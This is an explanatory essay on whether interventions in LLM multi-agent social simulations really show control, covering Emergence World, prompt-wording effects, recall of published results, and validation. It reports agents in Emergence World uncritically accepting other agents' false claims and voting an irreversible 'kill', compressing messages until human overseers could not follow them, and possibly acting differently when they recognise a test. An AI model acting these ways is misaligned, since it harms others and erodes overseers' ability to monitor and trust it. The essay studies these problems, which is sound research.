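The project page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. The company published results in September 2026. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, the season lasted 16 days and tested how agents cope with unexpected events such as phishing attacks and disinformation campaigns. In one case, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and, as a result, voted to "kill" a member of the population, a decision that nobody could reverse.

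Agents also compressed their messages until human observers could no longer follow many of them, according to *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish post about the study on the blog TIC's en la Web. The share of incomprehensible messages reached about 55% in Gemini's world, about 50% in GPT's and more than 40% in Claude's. It was around 20% for DeepSeek and below 5% for Qwen and Mistral. One stock phrase, "ledger remembers who", appeared nearly 5,000 times.

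Such shorthand isn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Colleagues who share months of records also develop abbreviations that outsiders can't follow, and the blog post rejects the idea of a universal secret language. But the shorthand makes every other kind of drift harder to notice, because a designer who can't understand half the messages can't tell a harmless abbreviation from a plan to break a rule. Because of the differences between models, a supervisor who can easily read one population's messages may not understand those of another population with the same rules.

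The new season only partly answers the objection about small models, because the researchers changed the models and added the shocks at the same time. Grok's population collapsed again, before the halfway point, which suggests that its first collapse was not just an accident of one run or one version of the model. It is unknown whether the shocks hastened the second collapse. Running the same larger models without shocks would separate the agents' own drift from the effects of the shocks.

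## How far the experiments show control

A pattern that appears after an intervention may have been caused by something else. The basic test of control compares many runs with the intervention to many without it, which shows whether a difference exceeds chance and whether the pattern also appears without the intervention. But many interventions are text, so a difference may come from one particular phrasing, or from a published result that the model learned in training. The rules of the simulated world may also produce the expected pattern whatever the agents decide. Testing each of these explanations requires a separate comparison.

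### Chance differences between runs

Runs of the same simulation can produce very different results. In a simulated market described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the final market share of a provider called Orion Labs ranged from 7% to 81% across 50 runs. The runs used ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws, under each of five privacy conditions. The lowest and highest shares came from different conditions, so a designer who ran each of those two conditions only once could have attributed a gain of 74 percentage points to the change in condition.

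Much of that gap came from the seed. In the five runs with the unlucky seed, one for each condition, a critical incident hit Orion Labs in round 7, before it had built a large share. As a result, these runs ended with shares between 7% and 44%. Designers can reduce this problem by using the same set of seeds for every condition and comparing runs that have the same seed.

The experiments still need many runs. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game with 24 agents, the letters Q and M, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then changed one detail at a time and ran each version 20 times.

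| Version | Runs ending on M (of 20) | Rounds until near-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 16.1 |
| Memory written as a story | 9 | 15.6 |
| Memory written as computer data | 6 | 17.6 |
| Oldest memories first | 9 | 19.9 |
| Score counts the whole game | 7 | 14.9 |
| Different pairing rule | 11 | 19.4 |
| Random choice after any unreadable reply | 7 | 15.3 |
| First-person instructions | 20 | 5.3 |

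The number of runs ending on M rose from 7 to 11 under the new pairing rule, but this isn't clear evidence that the rule had an effect. The 95% confidence intervals, 18% to 57% and 34% to 74%, overlap widely, and both include an even split. A designer would need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Counting the 24 agents separately wouldn't help, because agents in the same run influence one another. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) therefore treats each run as one observation.

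### Prompt wording

Chance can't explain the last row of the table. The original prompt has the model answer as an outside observer who says what Player 1 should pick. When Downes and colleagues wrote the instructions as if the model were the player, all 20 populations settled on M, about three times as fast. This wording contradicts the original paper, so it isn't a fair reading of it. But someone rebuilding the game could easily use it by mistake and report that M always wins, when in the other versions either option seems about equally likely to win.

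With first-person instructions, the populations went to M, though tests on single agents did not predict this. In those tests, agents with empty memories chose M 59% of the time, down from 68% in the baseline, and agents that had failed twice leaned towards Q.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found a similar sensitivity in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They gave two GPT-5.2 agents the same strategic persona in either a plain or a descriptive format. Over 30 paired runs, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest effect of format was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 8 for DeepSeek.

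Interaction enlarged the effect for three of the four models and reduced it for DeepSeek. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Ye and colleagues also ran a social network of 100 agents, where writing personas as prose instead of bullet points changed how much agents interacted with others of the same opinion. A designer who tests wordings on single agents can therefore underestimate or overestimate their effect on a population.

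Designers can test whether an intervention's effect depends on prompt wording by writing the prompts for both conditions in several equivalent ways. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports such a check for its fake-news experiment. The instruction to show confirmation bias raised the share of believers by 23 percentage points with the original wording and by 16 with rephrased prompts. The effect persisted, and the drop is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

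Outsiders can rarely repeat this check exactly. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that in 77% of cases, readers would have to guess how the program built prompts and interpreted replies. None of the papers fully specified its main call to the model.

### Recalling a known result

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that agents in the naming game may be reproducing published research. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. The models were less reliable at predicting the ending.

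*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* reports that when models were asked how many opponents they thought they had, they always described a single one. The textbook advice for a two-player game is to keep the first choice that works. If all the agents in a population did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the whole group would never agree. Since the populations did agree, the agents must have adjusted to later partners. This is a good argument against simple recall, though a model's answers to questions about a game may not match how it plays.

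Asking a model what it recognises shows what it could recall, but not whether recall affected its choices. A stronger test is to disguise a familiar experiment and see whether the results change. *The PIMMUR Principles* did this for social balance theory, which predicts that relationships among three people settle into consistent patterns, such as two friends with a shared enemy. In the original set-up, the prompt listed who was friends with whom, and 60.7% of the groups of three ended up balanced. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%.

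This fall is evidence of recall, but the new version also removed information. An agent that misjudges who its friends are can't balance its relationships even if it tries. A version that listed the relationships in unfamiliar terms would separate the two causes.

Models often recognise the experiment they are in. Given the instructions from the 576 studies in the *PIMMUR* audit, six recent models identified the experiment 65% of the time. Older models did so 51% of the time in a pilot review. *PIMMUR* interprets the increase as a sign that more capable models make worse subjects, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of experiments.

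### Patterns built into the simulated world

In Project Sid, Altera kept the constitution fixed to test whether campaigning alone changed tax payments. A broader check is to leave the simulated world unchanged and replace the agents with ones that choose at random or follow simple rules. Zhang and colleagues, who built the simulation platform SOCIOVERSE2, made this comparison in a model of segregation in Chicago.

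The simulation used 19,235 agents to represent 2.65 million residents. The researchers moved 15% of households to random places to see whether segregation would return. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly. For Black and White residents, the index was 0.835 in the 2010 census and 0.716 after the random moves. The table shows the index 15 steps later, with the same map and the same limits on movement.

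| How agents chose where to live | Black–White dissimilarity |
|---|---|
| At random | About 0.05 |
| Schelling's rule, random destination | 0.743 |
| Schelling's rule, best destination | 0.788 |
| Language model | 0.782 |
| Separate threshold for each group | 0.875 |

The random agents show that the map alone doesn't produce segregation. But Schelling's rule did as well as the language model on this measure, so the result is little evidence that agents need a language model. The language model did better when Zhang and colleagues looked at more groups, because the rules that reached or passed the census figure for Black and White residents produced too much segregation between Asian and White residents.

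Zhang and colleagues also tested a smaller area of the city with parts of the set-up removed. When the prompt left out race, segregation fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110. When they removed the limits on movement, segregation rose past the census level, so the designers' limits helped determine where it stopped. The designers also gave the model each group's ideal share of neighbours like themselves, taken from published studies, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the groups' different preferences arose without any hand-coded rule is too strong.

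The same check works for an intervention. If a housing subsidy reduces segregation even when agents move at random, the effect comes from the map and the movement limits, not from the agents' decisions.

Barrie and Törnberg raise a related objection to the naming game. Its code cuts an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which makes another match on that name more likely. The *Reply* answers that this rule acts on pairs of agents and can't by itself explain agreement across a population. Running the game without the rule would show how much the rule contributes to that agreement.

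### How researchers validate their simulations

Ruling out these explanations shows that an intervention worked inside a simulation. To claim that it would work among people, researchers also need evidence that the agents resemble people in the relevant way. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers had tried to show this resemblance. They searched Scopus in March 2025, found 209 papers, and checked the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept 35 papers in which several interacting language-model agents were meant to reproduce human social behaviour.

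Of the 35 papers, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 of those used nothing else. Researchers, crowdworkers or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable, or the papers pointed to a loose resemblance to well-known social patterns. About half of the papers made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but several compared the wrong thing. For example, a realistic writing style is poor evidence that a simulated social network spreads rumours as a real one does. Most papers reported only a single run.

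One person classified all the papers, and the search was too early to include the studies from 2026. But the later *PIMMUR* audit suggests that the problem persists. Of the studies that gave enough detail to judge, only 36% met its standard for comparison with real human data.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may make simulations harder to validate, because it is hard to trace why a model made a decision. In their view, these simulations fall awkwardly between simple theoretical models, which people can understand fully, and models fitted closely to data. They suggest using the simulations mainly to explore ideas at an early stage.

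Researchers can reply that exploratory models don't need to predict anything. Schelling's grid model doesn't forecast any real neighbourhood, yet it showed that mild preferences can produce strong segregation. This reply holds if researchers claim only that something could happen and then test the idea by other means. It is weaker for language-model agents, because a reader can't trace their behaviour the way they can follow Schelling's rule from one move to the next and see why the clusters form.

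The reply fails once a researcher recommends a policy or predicts the size of its effect. Ye and colleagues argue that the scope of a claim should match the checks behind it.

### Rebuilding the classic models

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models can take over from hand-written rules in ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's segregation, flocking birds and spreading rumours. The populations had between 40 and 810 agents. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B made the decisions in turn, choosing from the same actions as the original rules. Zhang and colleagues scored each run against the average of ten rule-based runs:

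score = 1 − √(average squared relative error)

A run that missed every measure by 10% would score 0.9. The rule-based runs themselves averaged 0.911 because they varied by chance. The language models came close to that level, averaging 0.898, 0.900 and 0.885, though each had only three runs per task.

Results on some tasks were weaker than the average. All three models fell well short in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between fixed strategies, where the rules almost always give the same result and any departure lowers the score. They also varied widely on flocking, which requires exact directions of movement.

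Two simulations can reach the same outcome by different paths, so Zhang and colleagues also followed Schelling's model step by step. When the language model received only the neighbourhood statistics that Schelling's rule uses, the population followed the same course as under the rule, and every agent was satisfied by step 12. When the prompt also described moving costs, patience and confidence in staying put, the population reached the same segregated state at step 18. A designer who stopped both versions at step 12 might have concluded that moving costs prevent segregation, when in this test they only delayed it.

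This comparison helps check the software, but it can't show that the agents behave like people, because it compares them with another simulation. Textbooks also describe these ten models, so recalling those descriptions could help the language models score well.

### Collective results without human decisions

In June 2026, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared agents with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours. The researchers called the options "green" and "brown" instead of "cooperate" and "defect" to make the game harder for the models to recognise. They tried nine models and chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to people's.

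Cooperation among the chosen model's agents broadly followed the human experiment, falling early and then levelling off. Some of this match comes from picking the best of nine models. On average, the agents cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

Cooperation varied much more among people than among agents, with a standard deviation between players of 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents. Low variance among agents was also found elsewhere. Suppose a small reward influences only players who cooperate between 15% and 43% of the time. If cooperation rates in both groups follow a bell curve, the reward would influence about 96% of the agents but only 54% of the people.

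The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. After the agents cooperated, their chance of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points at the same level of cooperation among neighbours. After they defected, their chance of cooperating changed with their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction to people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

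An invented example shows why this matters for steering. Let x be the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated last time, and suppose the chance of cooperating is

people: 0.27 + 0.1x

agents: 0.03 + 0.9x

The agents and the people both settle at 30% cooperation, so a researcher who checked only the average would see a perfect match. If 10% of each population is then replaced with evenly scattered players who always cooperate, cooperation among the remaining agents rises to 63%, because each new cooperator encourages others, but among the remaining people it rises only to 31%. The two invented formulas differ by an average of 27 points over the possible values of x, less than the 39 points measured in the study.

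Similarly, according to the study, matching the average may be enough to forecast cooperation under conditions close to the original experiment, but designing an intervention requires knowing how individuals respond.

### When AI agents are the subject

If companies use AI agents to make these same choices, the jump to 63% is the result they need to know, and a difference from human behaviour is no longer an error. *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore exempts studies concerned only with how a particular group of machines behaves.

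Recall also matters less, since an agent that repeats a successful choice because it learned to do so from a textbook will probably do the same in a real market. Results can still mislead an operator if agents behave differently when they recognise an experiment. Testing them on ordinary work with the usual instructions would reduce that risk.

Chance, wording and built-in rules can still create a false impression of control over any population. Unlike a researcher studying people, however, the operator can run the test with the same model, prompts, memory and rules as the working system. Changing any of these can invalidate the result. For example, Ye and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agents cooperated when given a plain persona and would have passed a safety test, but they mostly defected when given the same persona rewritten in a more descriptive style.
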